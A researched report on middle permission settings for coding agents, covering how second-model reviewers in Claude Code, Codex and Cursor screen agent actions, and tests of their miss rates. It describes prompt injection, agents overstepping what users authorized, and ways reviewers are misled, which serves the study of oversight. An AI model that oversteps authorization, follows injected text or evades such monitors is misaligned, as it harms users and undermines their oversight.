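# Middle permission settings for AI agents and whether they keep users from turning safeguards off

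## Permission modes and the choice between them

A coding agent connects a language model to a user's computer, letting it read and edit files, run commands and use the network to finish a task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in Cursor's code editor. Because the agent's commands can usually reach the user's own files, accounts and passwords, each product has permission modes, which set what the agent may do alone and what needs approval. Users can approve nearly every action by hand or switch the checks off. In spring 2026 all three developers added a setting in between, in which a second model screens the agent's actions, partly to offer something safer to people who were running agents with no checks. Those people may not be the ones who took it up, since the setting also suits anyone who was tired of approving actions by hand.

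### One task under three settings

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent finds the fault and has to edit two source files, install a missing package and push the result to the team's shared repository.

According to Anthropic, in Claude Code's Manual mode the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The developer therefore gets a permission prompt for the edits, the install and the push. Each prompt is a request to approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it. This is manual review, and if the developer is away, the agent waits for an answer.

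Auto mode is Claude Code's main middle option, a setting that interrupts less than manual review but keeps some safeguard that the no-checks setting drops. In auto mode, the edits inside the project folder proceed without review. The install and the push go to a second model, which by default allows packages already declared in the project's files and allows pushes to the repository the developer is working in. It blocks a push that would carry passwords to a public repository. It also blocks a force push, which overwrites the shared history, unless the developer has named that particular push.

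In bypass mode, which Claude Code labels bypassPermissions, all of these actions run immediately. But rules that forbid a specific command still apply, and a command that would delete the user's home folder still brings up a prompt. Users can turn off that prompt too, with a variable named CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS.

The settings differ most when something goes wrong. For example, an attacker might have added a line to the package's documentation telling any AI agent to upload the user's passwords. Hiding hostile instructions in text that an agent reads is called prompt injection. Under manual review, the developer can refuse the upload if they are still reading the prompts, but their attention can decline as prompts pile up, which is called approval fatigue. Under auto mode, the second model can block the upload. In bypass mode, the agent's own training is almost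 the only safeguard.

### What the three products offer

The table follows the current documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI (*Agent approvals & security*) and Cursor (*Run Modes*). In the table and afterwards, a sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces on the files and network the agent's commands can reach.

| Product and setting | What runs without asking the user | What happens to other actions | Type |
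|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Manual | File reads in the project, read-only commands | Prompt to the user | Manual review |
| Claude Code: acceptEdits | Also edits and common file commands inside the project | Prompt to the user | Middle option |
| Claude Code: plan | Reading and exploring; normally no edits before the user approves a plan | Second model or prompt to the user | Planning stage |
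| Claude Code: auto | Reads, project edits and whatever the second model approves | Block; prompts return after repeated blocks | Middle option |
| Claude Code: dontAsk | What Manual runs unasked, plus actions the user approved in advance | Refusal with no prompt | Middle option |
| Claude Code: bypassPermissions | Almost everything | Prompt or refusal for a few actions | Bypass mode |
| Codex: read-only | File reads | Prompt to the user | Manual review |
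| Codex: Ask for approval | Edits and commands inside a sandbox with no network | Prompt to the user | Manual review with a sandbox |
| Codex: Auto-review | The same | Second model | Middle option |
| Codex: Full Access | Everything, with no sandbox | No check | Bypass mode |
| Cursor: Allowlist | Calls on a saved list; sandboxed commands if the user turns sandboxing on | Prompt to the user | Middle option |
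| Cursor: Auto-review | Listed calls, sandboxed commands and whatever the second model approves | Another attempt by the agent, or a prompt | Middle option |
| Cursor: Run Everything | Every call | No check | Bypass mode |

Some of these labels are debatable. Codex's Ask for approval lets most work through. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of its middle option, gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted a person. Ask for approval still belongs with manual review, because a person decides on the actions that leave the sandbox, and those are the ones that can do damage outside it. Cursor's Allowlist becomes manual review if the user leaves the list empty and the sandbox off.

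The companies also differ in how easily users can reach their bypass modes. Claude Code leaves bypassPermissions out of the menu until the user starts a session with it enabled, and then shows a warning the user must accept once. In the ChatGPT desktop app, according to OpenAI's guide *权限* ("Permissions"), users must go to the settings to switch on Auto-review, the middle option, just as they must for Full Access, the bypass mode.

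### Four kinds of middle option

The mildest middle setting is acceptEdits, which lets the agent change files in the project without asking. The developer reviews the changes afterwards in an editor or a comparison tool. For edits under version control, this is often good enough because they can be reverted. A network request cannot be undone that way, and the agent must still ask before running most other commands.

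An allow rule is a saved instruction that lets a type of command run without a prompt. How much it allows depends on its wording. A rule for `npm test` covers one project's tests. A rule for every command that begins with `python` covers practically anything, since a Python program can delete files or contact a server just as a shell command can. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written that rule, and one configuration file permanently allowed Codex to launch a second copy of itself in bypass mode. A user with such a rule still has prompts turned on but sees very few that matter. Claude Code's auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on, because they would otherwise let commands skip the second model.

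A sandbox restricts commands without relying on anyone's judgment. If it blocks network access, a command inside it cannot upload a password, however persuasive the injected instruction was. The sandbox does not protect what is inside it, so a sandboxed command in Claude Code can still delete the project folder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", since each new capability needs configuring. Default boundaries differ between products. Codex blocks network access, so the agent has to ask before installing a package. Cursor's default list of reachable hosts includes the main JavaScript and Python package registries, so the same install can run in the sandbox without review.

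In automated review, a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Like a person, the reviewer can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. The three products use the reviewer differently. In Codex, it judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox, and the sandbox's limits don't change; OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the arrangement as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Cursor checks its saved list first, then tries the sandbox, and sends the remaining actions to the reviewer. Claude Code's auto mode works with or without a sandbox, and without one, protection depends much more on the reviewer. Two people who both report using "auto" may therefore have quite different protection.

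### How the middle option arrived

Until spring 2026, users usually had to choose between frequent permission prompts and none. Trębacz and colleagues write that before their release, Codex users could choose only between a default mode that needed frequent approval and Full Access. As general history, this is slightly oversimplified, because allow rules and sandboxes already existed, but both needed some setup before a user could leave an agent to do a large task unattended.

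Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the first of the three on 24 March as a research preview for Team plan customers, and general availability followed on 10 July. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April, about a week before Trębacz and colleagues published their account on the 30th. Cursor released its own Auto-review on 29 May. A week earlier, it had stopped offering new users a mode named Ask Every Time, and they can now get the same behavior only by choosing Allowlist and leaving the list empty. Other companies have added similar modes. Snowflake, a data company, once offered only Default Approvals and Bypass Approvals for its coding agent, but has since added an auto mode with a model as reviewer (*Permission modes*). Anthropic and Cursor have also made automated review the default for new users, while Codex still asks the person by default.

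### Why the developers offer it

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI explain the motive most fully. They argue that the friction of constant approval is itself a security problem, because some frustrated users switch to Full Access, while others write allow rules that are far too broad or keep approving commands they have not understood. Anthropic's March announcement likewise presented auto mode as a safer alternative to the command-line flag that skips permissions.

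Drawing people away from bypass was never the only reason for offering a middle option. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Cursor's account of its design, Gomes and McPeak start from the problem that users stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them. By that argument, the middle option would be a success if it replaced manual review. By August Anthropic was openly arguing for that replacement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), based mainly on tests in which automated review did as well as human approval or better. Productivity is another reason, because agents that stop every few minutes are worth less to the people who pay for them, and all three companies say they want agents to work longer without interruption.

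These aims can conflict. A company that wants fewer people in bypass mode would make the middle option attractive to them without encouraging careful reviewers to switch. But if the company thinks hardly anyone reviews carefully, and it also gains when agents run longer, it has no reason to avoid encouraging careful reviewers to switch too.

### Two reviews from outside the companies

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic papers, with five commercial agents they tested in May and June 2026. They found that the commercial products tend toward one of two extremes. Either the user answers a great many prompts, or a model does the reviewing with little transparency or user control. In the most striking case, the ordinary Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though a permission was set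 to "Needs approval". The only ways they found to prevent this were to block the tool or cut off its access. They are less critical of Codex, because its Auto-review is an explicit setting that is off by default, but they note that users cannot enable it for only some tools.

The middle option may carry a moderate level of risk, but Michael and Roesner place it near the low end for user control. Their criticism seems too strong for current coding agents. Claude Code users can stay in auto mode and still require a prompt before every push, and Cursor users can write plain-English instructions about what to block. Cursor's instructions only steer the reviewing model, so they don't guarantee that an action will be blocked.

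Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, counted the safeguards in 21 deployed systems as of April 2026, alongside 59 papers and 26 security plugins. Limits on scope, such as permitted folders, appeared in 16 of the systems, approval of individual actions in 15 and written policies in 14. They argue that a human must stay involved, because only the user knows what the user meant and because an attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool its reviewer. They also criticize how that involvement works today, because each click on "always allow" widens what the agent may do, and only two of the 21 systems offered any way to narrow it again.

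Wang and colleagues write that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe, and they treat this as market evidence that full automation doesn't work. This claim is now outdated. Auto mode had launched the month before their cutoff, and Codex's Auto-review came out in the same month. With these products, the model's verdict is now the only one for many individual commands. Someone could still defend the claim because of the word "alone", since the products also keep fixed rules and bring the user back in after repeated blocks. Both reviews cover what products contain, and neither measured which settings people choose.

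### Bypass on a laptop and bypass in a container

Turning off the checks is much less risky on a machine that holds nothing of value. Anthropic tells users to run bypassPermissions only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines without internet access, where the agent cannot damage the host computer. If Codex's own sandbox won't run in a container, OpenAI similarly tells users to build the isolation into the container and then use Full Access inside it. Cursor's cloud agents each get a dedicated machine and never ask for approval.

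OpenAI warns that a malicious project can still steal anything available inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials. Even so, running an agent without checks in a disposable container is very different from doing so on a laptop full of company passwords, and a simple count of bypass sessions combines the two. If a developer switches from bypass in a well-sealed container to auto mode on a laptop, the count falls and the change looks like a move toward safety, even though the developer may have taken on more risk.

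### Two rival answers

On one view, the middle option mostly attracts people who would otherwise have used bypass mode and who now keep some checks (diversion from bypass). On the other view, it mostly attracts people who would otherwise have read the prompts themselves and who now leave the decisions to a model (diversion from manual review), and some of them later drop that safeguard too (onward switching).

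Records that follow the same users over time would help distinguish the two views. If the first is right, most people who adopt the middle option should be those who had been running bypass sessions on ordinary machines, those sessions should become rarer after the launch, and few adopters should return to them. If the second is right, most adopters should be people who had been answering prompts, and bypass use should hold steady or grow.

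The number of users in each permission mode doesn't show how many people switched between modes. Suppose 75 of 100 developers use manual review and 25 use bypass. A year after a middle option launches, 15 use manual review, 60 use the middle option and 25 use bypass. The bypass total would be the same if no bypass users had switched, or if 20 had moved to the middle option while 20 former manual reviewers passed through it into bypass. The share of users in bypass can also mislead. If 100 new users join the original group and all start in the middle option, that share falls from 25% to 12.5% even if nobody leaves bypass.

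Counts of how many people use each mode also don't show what people do in that mode. Someone who gives an agent longer jobs because it interrupts less takes on extra risk, even if each action is safer (the volume effect). If employers come to expect unattended agents, this norm shift also affects people who never chose the setting for themselves.

Even good records of past behavior are an imperfect guide to what users would have chosen without a middle option. A developer who moves from manual review to auto mode in June might otherwise have given up on prompts a week later and turned everything off. The records would show a move away from manual review, even though auto mode had kept the developer out of bypass mode. Detecting such cases requires a comparison with similar people who were never offered the middle option.

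## What theory predicts when a middle option is added

Moving a session from bypass mode to a middle option usually removes far more risk than moving one from manual review adds. A middle option can therefore reduce harm even if most of its users used to review actions themselves. The share of former reviewers at which it stops reducing harm depends mainly on how well they were reviewing.

### Weighing the two kinds of switch

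Let h_S be the expected harm in a session under manual review (S for supervised), h_M the expected harm under the middle option and h_B the expected harm in bypass mode. Suppose the middle option draws a share *a* of all sessions out of bypass mode and a share *b* out of manual review. Each session that leaves manual review adds h_M − h_S, and each session that leaves bypass saves h_B − h_M. The total change is:

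change in harm = b(h_M − h_S) − a(h_B − h_M)

If the middle option is riskier than manual review and safer than bypass, both brackets are positive, and the two effects cancel when:

a/b = (h_M − h_S) / (h_B − h_M)

Harm falls if *a/b* is above this break-even ratio and rises if it is below.

Expected harm in a session is the number of dangerous actions the agent attempts, times the miss rate, times the average damage from a miss. If attempts and damage are the same in every setting, only the miss rates matter. For example, a careful human reviewer might miss 5 of every 100 dangerous actions and an automated reviewer might miss 17, while bypass mode lets all 100 through. Each session that switches from manual to automated review then adds 12 misses per 100 attempts, and each that switches from bypass removes 83. The break-even ratio of sessions leaving bypass to sessions leaving manual review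 is 12/83, or about 0.14, so one session that leaves bypass makes up for about seven that leave manual review.

Of those three inputs, only the 17 is a measurement. Anthropic got it by running auto mode's reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. The 100 follows from the definition of bypass mode, and is slightly too high for Claude Code, which still prompts for a few actions. The 5 is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend much on it. Even if manual reviewers missed nothing, one session leaving bypass would still make up for about five leaving manual review. Anthropic's engineers acknowledged that the switch is "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers.

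Many people who use manual review aren't careful, though. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers missed 86.4% of planted dangerous commands, while auto mode missed 11%. With those figures, h_M − h_S is negative (11 − 86.4). Every switch to auto mode then reduces harm, including those from manual review, so there is no break-even ratio to meet.

Real users include both kinds of reviewer. If careful reviewers miss 5% of dangerous actions, habitual approvers miss 86.4% and the middle option misses 17%, then switching from manual review to the middle option raises average harm only if more than about 85% of the people who switch are careful. This threshold is rough because the miss rates come from different test sets. The testers saw commands that were meant to be clearly dangerous, while the 17% comes from cases where a real agent overreached on real tasks, and the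 danger often depended on what the user had authorized.

The middle option's own miss rate matters even more. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent stress test of auto mode, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate, which BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives as 81%. With a miss rate of 81% instead of 17%, the break-even ratio against a careful reviewer becomes 76/19, so four sessions would have to switch from bypass to auto mode to offset each one that switched from manual review.

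Bypass sessions in sealed containers are an exception. Their h_B may be lower than h_M on an ordinary laptop, so moving them to the middle option could increase harm.

### Where the middle option's users come from

The simplest prediction of *a* and *b* comes from a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Each option has a fixed value, and people choose it with a probability equal to its value divided by the total value of all the options. A new option then takes users from the existing ones in proportion to their shares (proportional substitution). If 75 of 100 sessions use manual review and 25 use bypass, three quarters of the middle option's sessions come from manual review, and *a/b* is one third. That is well above 0.14, so harm falls even if every reviewer is careful. With the same miss rates, proportional substitution reduces harm whenever bypass initially had more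 than about 13% of sessions.

*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) uses buses to illustrate a well-known flaw in Luce's rule. A traveler takes the bus 60% of the time and the train 40%. The bus company then adds two more buses that differ only in color. Luce's rule predicts that the train's share will fall to 18%, since it now competes with three buses instead of one. But a traveler who doesn't care about color would still take the train 40% of the time and divide the rest among the buses. A new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles, which the psychologist Amos Tversky called the similarity effect in 1972.

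Which setting automated review resembles depends on what a developer pays attention to. It is close to bypass mode for a developer who mainly notices interruptions, because neither asks for approval very often, and closer to manual review for one who mainly wants something to check the agent's actions. In six studies, Urminsky's *Similarity in Context* found that what people treat as similar shifts with time and with cues in the context, so an intermediate option can take share from either neighbor. A company's description of the feature could be one such cue. Anthropic's engineering post called auto mode "a safer way to skip permissions", which puts it beside bypass, while OpenAI described Auto-review as a change of reviewer, which puts it beside manual review.

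The compromise effect is the tendency to prefer the middle option. In *Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992), one group chose between cameras priced at about $170 and $240, and split evenly. A second group could also choose a $470 camera, and 57% of that group chose the $240 camera while 22% chose the cheapest one. *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989) tested 372 business students on products such as calculators and televisions, and found that an option's share averaged about 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle.

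Simonson proposed that people who are unsure which feature matters more choose the middle option because it is the easiest to justify. That might describe a developer whose manager wants both speed and security. But the prediction that people would favor the middle more strongly if they had to defend their choices held in a pilot study and failed in the larger one.

On this theory, a middle setting gets more users than we would expect from comparing it with each alternative separately. We can't tell from the theory alone which alternative they leave. Most of the experiments are also an imperfect match for permission modes, because they add an extreme product, which makes an existing product the middle option. With permission modes, the middle option is the one being added.

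Simonson and Tversky ran experiments of that kind. When people chose between a $40 cassette player and a $150 one, 51% picked the $40 one and 49% the $150 one. When a $65 player was also available, 48% picked it, 9% the $40 one and 43% the $150 one. Nearly all of the middle option's buyers seem to be people who would otherwise have bought the cheapest player, a pattern Simonson and Tversky call polarization. They suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that people see quality as the goal of a purchase and price as a means, so they avoid the lowest quality more than the highest price.

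In another of their experiments, adding a middle option even increased the share of people who chose an extreme one. Given two dental insurance plans, 43% chose the one with better coverage. When they could also choose a middle plan that was fairly expensive for what it covered, 55% chose the plan with the best coverage.

For coding agents, the prediction depends on which feature users treat as the goal. If it is safety, bypass mode is the extreme they avoid, and the middle option takes most of its users from bypass mode. If it is getting work done without interruption, manual review is the extreme they avoid. Bypass mode might then gain users when the middle option launches, even though that option is meant to replace it.

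The table compares the theories, starting from 75 sessions in manual review and 25 in bypass. The middle option has the same basic appeal as bypass. In the similarity rows, it splits users only with its neighbor. In the compromise rows, an option loses half its appeal if it is an extreme that people avoid. The last column uses miss rates of 5, 17 and 100, so it assumes careful reviewers. These assumptions are illustrative, and the results are rounded.

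| Theory | Manual review | Middle option | Bypass mode | Misses per 100 dangerous attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the middle option | 75 | 0 | 25 | 28.8 |
| Proportional substitution | 60 | 20 | 20 | 26.4 |
| Similarity: middle resembles bypass | 75 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 18.4 |
| Similarity: middle resembles manual review | 56 | 19 | 25 | 31.0 |
| Compromise: people avoid both extremes | 50 | 33 | 17 | 24.8 |
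| Compromise: people avoid only bypass | 67 | 22 | 11 | 18.2 |
| Compromise: people avoid only manual review | 43 | 29 | 29 | 35.6 |

Misses rise in two of the six cases, and the popularity of the middle option is a poor predictor of which two. Users choose it in 29 sessions in the worst case, 33 in a case where harm falls, and only 12.5 in one of the two best cases.

*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) pooled 142 experimental results on the compromise effect and found that people choose middle options more often than others. The effect varied greatly with experimental design. It was more likely with practical products and with features that people don't describe in numbers, both of which fit coding agents. It was less likely when researchers compared a choice of two options with a choice of three, the relevant comparison for a newly added setting.

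Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects and concluded that the compromise effect is among the best supported for real purchases. Lang also found that the experiments are still mostly unrealistic, above all because the choices cost participants nothing.

Unlike with these purchases, a developer can change a permission mode with a keystroke and try another the next day. Many users also keep the company's default and never choose a mode. I would therefore treat the compromise effect as a reason to expect the middle option to be popular, but as weak evidence about whom that option attracts.

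### What happens after the first choice

People who try the middle option may not stay there. Some will turn off the remaining checks after months without a problem, or because they get annoyed when the reviewer blocks harmless actions. Others will lose interest in bypass mode because the interruptions that led them to it have gone. The transition table below shows how these movements add up, using invented probabilities that a user in each setting will be in each of the three settings a month later.

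| Setting this month | Manual review next month | Middle option next month | Bypass mode next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Middle option | 0% | 94% | 6% |
| Bypass mode | 0% | 20% | 80% |

This example again starts with 75 users in manual review and 25 in bypass. In the first month, five bypass users move to the middle option and only 1.5 manual reviewers move to bypass, so the bypass group shrinks to 21.5. After six months it has 16.5 users, and a company that checked then could report that bypass use had fallen by a third. But by then the middle option has about 44 users, and 6% of them move to bypass each month, so the bypass group starts to grow again. It reaches 18 after a year and 22 after two years, and eventually settles at 23.

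Even this rebound wouldn't prove that the middle option had failed. If, without it, 2% of manual reviewers had still switched to bypass each month and nobody had left bypass, 54 of the 100 users would have been in bypass mode after two years. But if bypass use would have stayed at 25 without the middle option, the option achieved very little.

New users need separate treatment because they have no earlier setting to leave. If 100 of them start in the middle option because it is the default, then with the same monthly chances, 19 are in bypass after six months and 22 after a year. A count of people who switched from manual review would exclude these users, even if most of them would have started with manual review if they had joined a year earlier.

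These users may also never learn to review an agent's actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and someone who has spent a year in auto mode may be worse at that than someone who learned on permission prompts. If so, h_S rises over time. But if people mostly learn from prompts to click "approve", new users lose little by skipping them.

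### Risk compensation and the volume effect

All of these calculations hold the number of dangerous attempts fixed, which leaves out the volume effect. Let *v* be the factor by which dangerous attempts multiply when someone leaves manual review. The formula becomes:

change in harm = b(v × h_M − h_S) − a(h_B − h_M)

The multiplier applies only to former manual reviewers, since bypass users were already running agents without interruption. For the habitual approvers in Anthropic's experiment, the middle option stays safer until 11*v* reaches 86.4, which would require dangerous attempts to multiply by about 7.9. The margin is much smaller for careful reviewers. If their dangerous attempts double, one session leaving bypass offsets about three leaving manual review, down from seven.

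Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. If dangerous attempts also rose by 25%, the habitual approvers' misses would rise from 11 to about 14, still far below 86.4. But auto mode may not be the cause of the difference, since heavier users may be more likely to adopt it. Pull requests are also a rough measure of exposure, because an agent that runs overnight may take many more actions per pull request.

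Risk compensation is the usual explanation for an effect like this. The economist Sam Peltzman applied it to cars in 1975, arguing that drivers in safer cars would take more risks, which would cancel some of the benefit and shift some of the danger to pedestrians. A developer similarly weighs getting more unattended work done against the chance of damage. If a safeguard makes each hour of unattended work less dangerous, more hours become worthwhile.

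The main objection to this reasoning is that it predicts the direction of the response but little about its size. People can respond only to a change in risk that they notice, and safety is only one of the things that determine how much work they hand over. A developer also has a limited amount of work to hand over and a limited budget for it. The extra work would cancel the whole benefit only if the total amount of work grew by the same factor as the risk per task fell. If a 7.9-fold drop in risk per task led someone to run 2.8 times as much work, misses would still fall from 86.4 to about 31. Only trials and usage records can show how large the response is in practice.

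This objection is weaker for permission modes than for cars. Users will almost certainly notice that the prompts have stopped. More importantly, they could run the agent for longer even if they don't feel safer, because it now needs less of their attention. A careful reviewer might know that auto mode misses more than they do and still use it for twice as much work. Evidence against risk compensation therefore wouldn't rule out a volume effect. The extra work also has value, which the harm formula ignores, so some users could reasonably accept a modest increase in risk.

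### What the data would have to supply

To estimate *a* and *b*, researchers would need records of which setting each adopter used before and on what kind of machine, plus a comparison group that was never offered the middle option.

Comparing miss rates would require careful reviewers, habitual approvers and the automated reviewer to judge the same dangerous actions. If careful people tend to keep reviewing manually, the average reviewer is the wrong benchmark, so the human miss rates should come from people who switch from manual review.

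Measuring the volume effect requires counting dangerous attempts per user per month. Counts per session would hide it, because a job that runs all night may still be one session. A study of onward switching has to follow users for well over six months and track new users separately.

The last input to the formula is the damage that misses cause in real use. Anthropic has published a similar measure for sessions that its safety pipeline flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Converting these figures to harm per session would require knowing how often each kind of session gets flagged. For example, if the pipeline flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more frequent in auto mode, at 7.2 cases per 100,000 sessions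 against 6.3.

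## Tests of what automated review catches and misses

Published failure rates for auto mode range from 0% to 81%, which is wide enough to change the result of the break-even calculation. Most of the spread comes from differences in what testers gave the reviewer to judge. Some comes from actions that never reach the reviewer, so the order in which the product makes its decisions also affects the failure rate.

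### How auto mode decides

Claude Code takes each action through a fixed series of steps and stops at the first one that settles the matter.

1. **Saved rules.** A rule written by the user or employer can forbid a command, allow it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores the very broad allow rules.
2. **Reading and project edits.** Reading and searching files in the project needs no review. Neither do edits to files inside the project folder, apart from a list of protected files. Anthropic explains that reviewing routine edits would slow the work, and that users can check them afterwards through version control.
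3. **The classifier.** Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it gives a final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage is rarely needed.

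Anthropic instructs the classifier to compare the action with a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, then what the user authorized. The instructions define authorization narrowly. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as authorization. In March the list had more than twenty block rules. Anthropic's current documentation describes over forty kinds of blocked action, so the classifier people use today differs from the one Anthropic first tested.

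### What the classifier sees

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's proposed actions and the project's standing instructions to the agent. It doesn't read the agent's own prose, because the agent might argue for a bad action, for example by writing that the user had implicitly approved it. It also doesn't read the results of commands, since prompt injections come from files and web pages. A separate filter scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like an attack.

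Anthropic also tested the classifier with different inputs. When it also read the agent's messages and the command results, it did worse on overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. When it read only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The chosen design also has a drawback. If an agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never typed that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few facts from trusted sources. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks for such work and gives the classifier the result. It also checks whether a push is going to a public or private repository.

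### What follows a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. Users can also give approval in the conversation, but they have to be more specific than "You can force-push", for example by naming the branch.

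After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action. Unattended runs have no user to prompt, so in March Claude Code ended them at the limit. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. This is more convenient for overnight jobs, but a badly behaving agent no longer has to stop at the limit.

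### Codex reviews only requests to leave the sandbox

OpenAI's Auto-review checks a much smaller share of actions, because most run in the sandbox without needing review. In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review, and the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

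Claude Code's auto mode and Codex differ in how they handle a command that deletes a folder of source code inside the project. Auto mode normally sends the command to its classifier, which has a rule against irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Codex can run the command without review because it stays within the sandbox, although the sandbox would block uploading the folder.

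OpenAI's reviewer also receives different information. According to OpenAI, the reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and relevant command results, but not its hidden reasoning, and can run its own read-only checks. This lets it settle factual questions such as who owns a job, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written. Anthropic found that extra context made its classifier worse, but that finding may not apply to a different model with different instructions.

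Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer may still deny it.

### The developers' first tests

Anthropic published its first results in March, using three sets of actions.

| Test set | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% false alarms | 0.4% false alarms |
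| 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% misses | 17% misses |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% misses | 5.7% misses |

The second stage considers only what the first stage flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed. It cut false alarms by about 95% but let through roughly another tenth of the overeager actions. Anthropic could have shipped a stricter reviewer but decided that the interruptions weren't worth it.

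The 17% miss rate is the most realistic of these, but it is imprecise. It represents about nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The cases were actions that an employee refused or that were flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the first stage and compare designs, so the miss rate may be higher on new cases.

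In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. That suggests the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly users say what they want.

In April, Trębacz and colleagues reported that OpenAI's Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when they included attacks that deleted or altered data, although they thought most of the additional misses weren't serious. They didn't publish the number of cases in each set. They acknowledged that red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

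OpenAI measured false alarms by running Auto-review on requests that employees had already approved. Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. Counting the other 0.9% as false alarms assumes that the employees were right to approve those requests. OpenAI also warns that people approve commands without fully understanding them, so some of those denials may have been correct.

### Independent tests with harder tasks

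*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode in April on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs have similar names. Others involved deleting old code branches or stored files, or restarting services. The researchers decided in advance which items each request covered, and counted any action that affected something else as dangerous.

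The agent made 253 changes, 142 of them dangerous, and auto mode allowed 115 of the dangerous ones (81%). This was partly because auto mode exempts edits to project files from review. These edits accounted for 93 of the changes, including 51 dangerous ones, and manual review would have prompted the developer before each. But the classifier also made errors on the actions it did review, missing 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones.

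These error rates are high partly because the test was designed to be difficult. The researchers placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they warn against comparing their result directly with Anthropic's 17%. They also used simulated tools and a single agent model, and had another model grade the actions. A human who checked 50 of its grades agreed with 44. The study had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better on the same requests. They may also not know whose job is being cancelled if they see only the command.

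Auto mode had little practical benefit over bypass mode. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 38 in bypass mode. Auto mode was much stricter when the request involved production systems or other high-impact targets. The false alarm rate was 34.8% for these targets, compared with 9.2% for low-impact ones, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

A newer test, reported in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), counted how many whole tasks ended in harm. On 682 coding tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% of runs with no approval step and 14.8% of runs with auto mode. On another 102 tasks, where the text of the command gave no sign of the harm, the figures were 71.6% and 62.7%. Each of those 102 tasks also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless versions.

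Wu and colleagues ran the real Claude Code program with its own rules, but used another company's model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the classifier. Their figures therefore measure how well auto mode's design works with substitute models, and Claude models might do better or worse. The runs with no approval used a different agent program, which also makes the comparison with them imperfect.

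The researchers built an alternative called Caper, which first runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and shows the reviewer what changed. When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier, with the same two models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. This is good evidence that many of the misses happened because the classifier lacked information. A human who reads only the command in a permission prompt has much the same problem.

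### Red-teaming by Apollo Research

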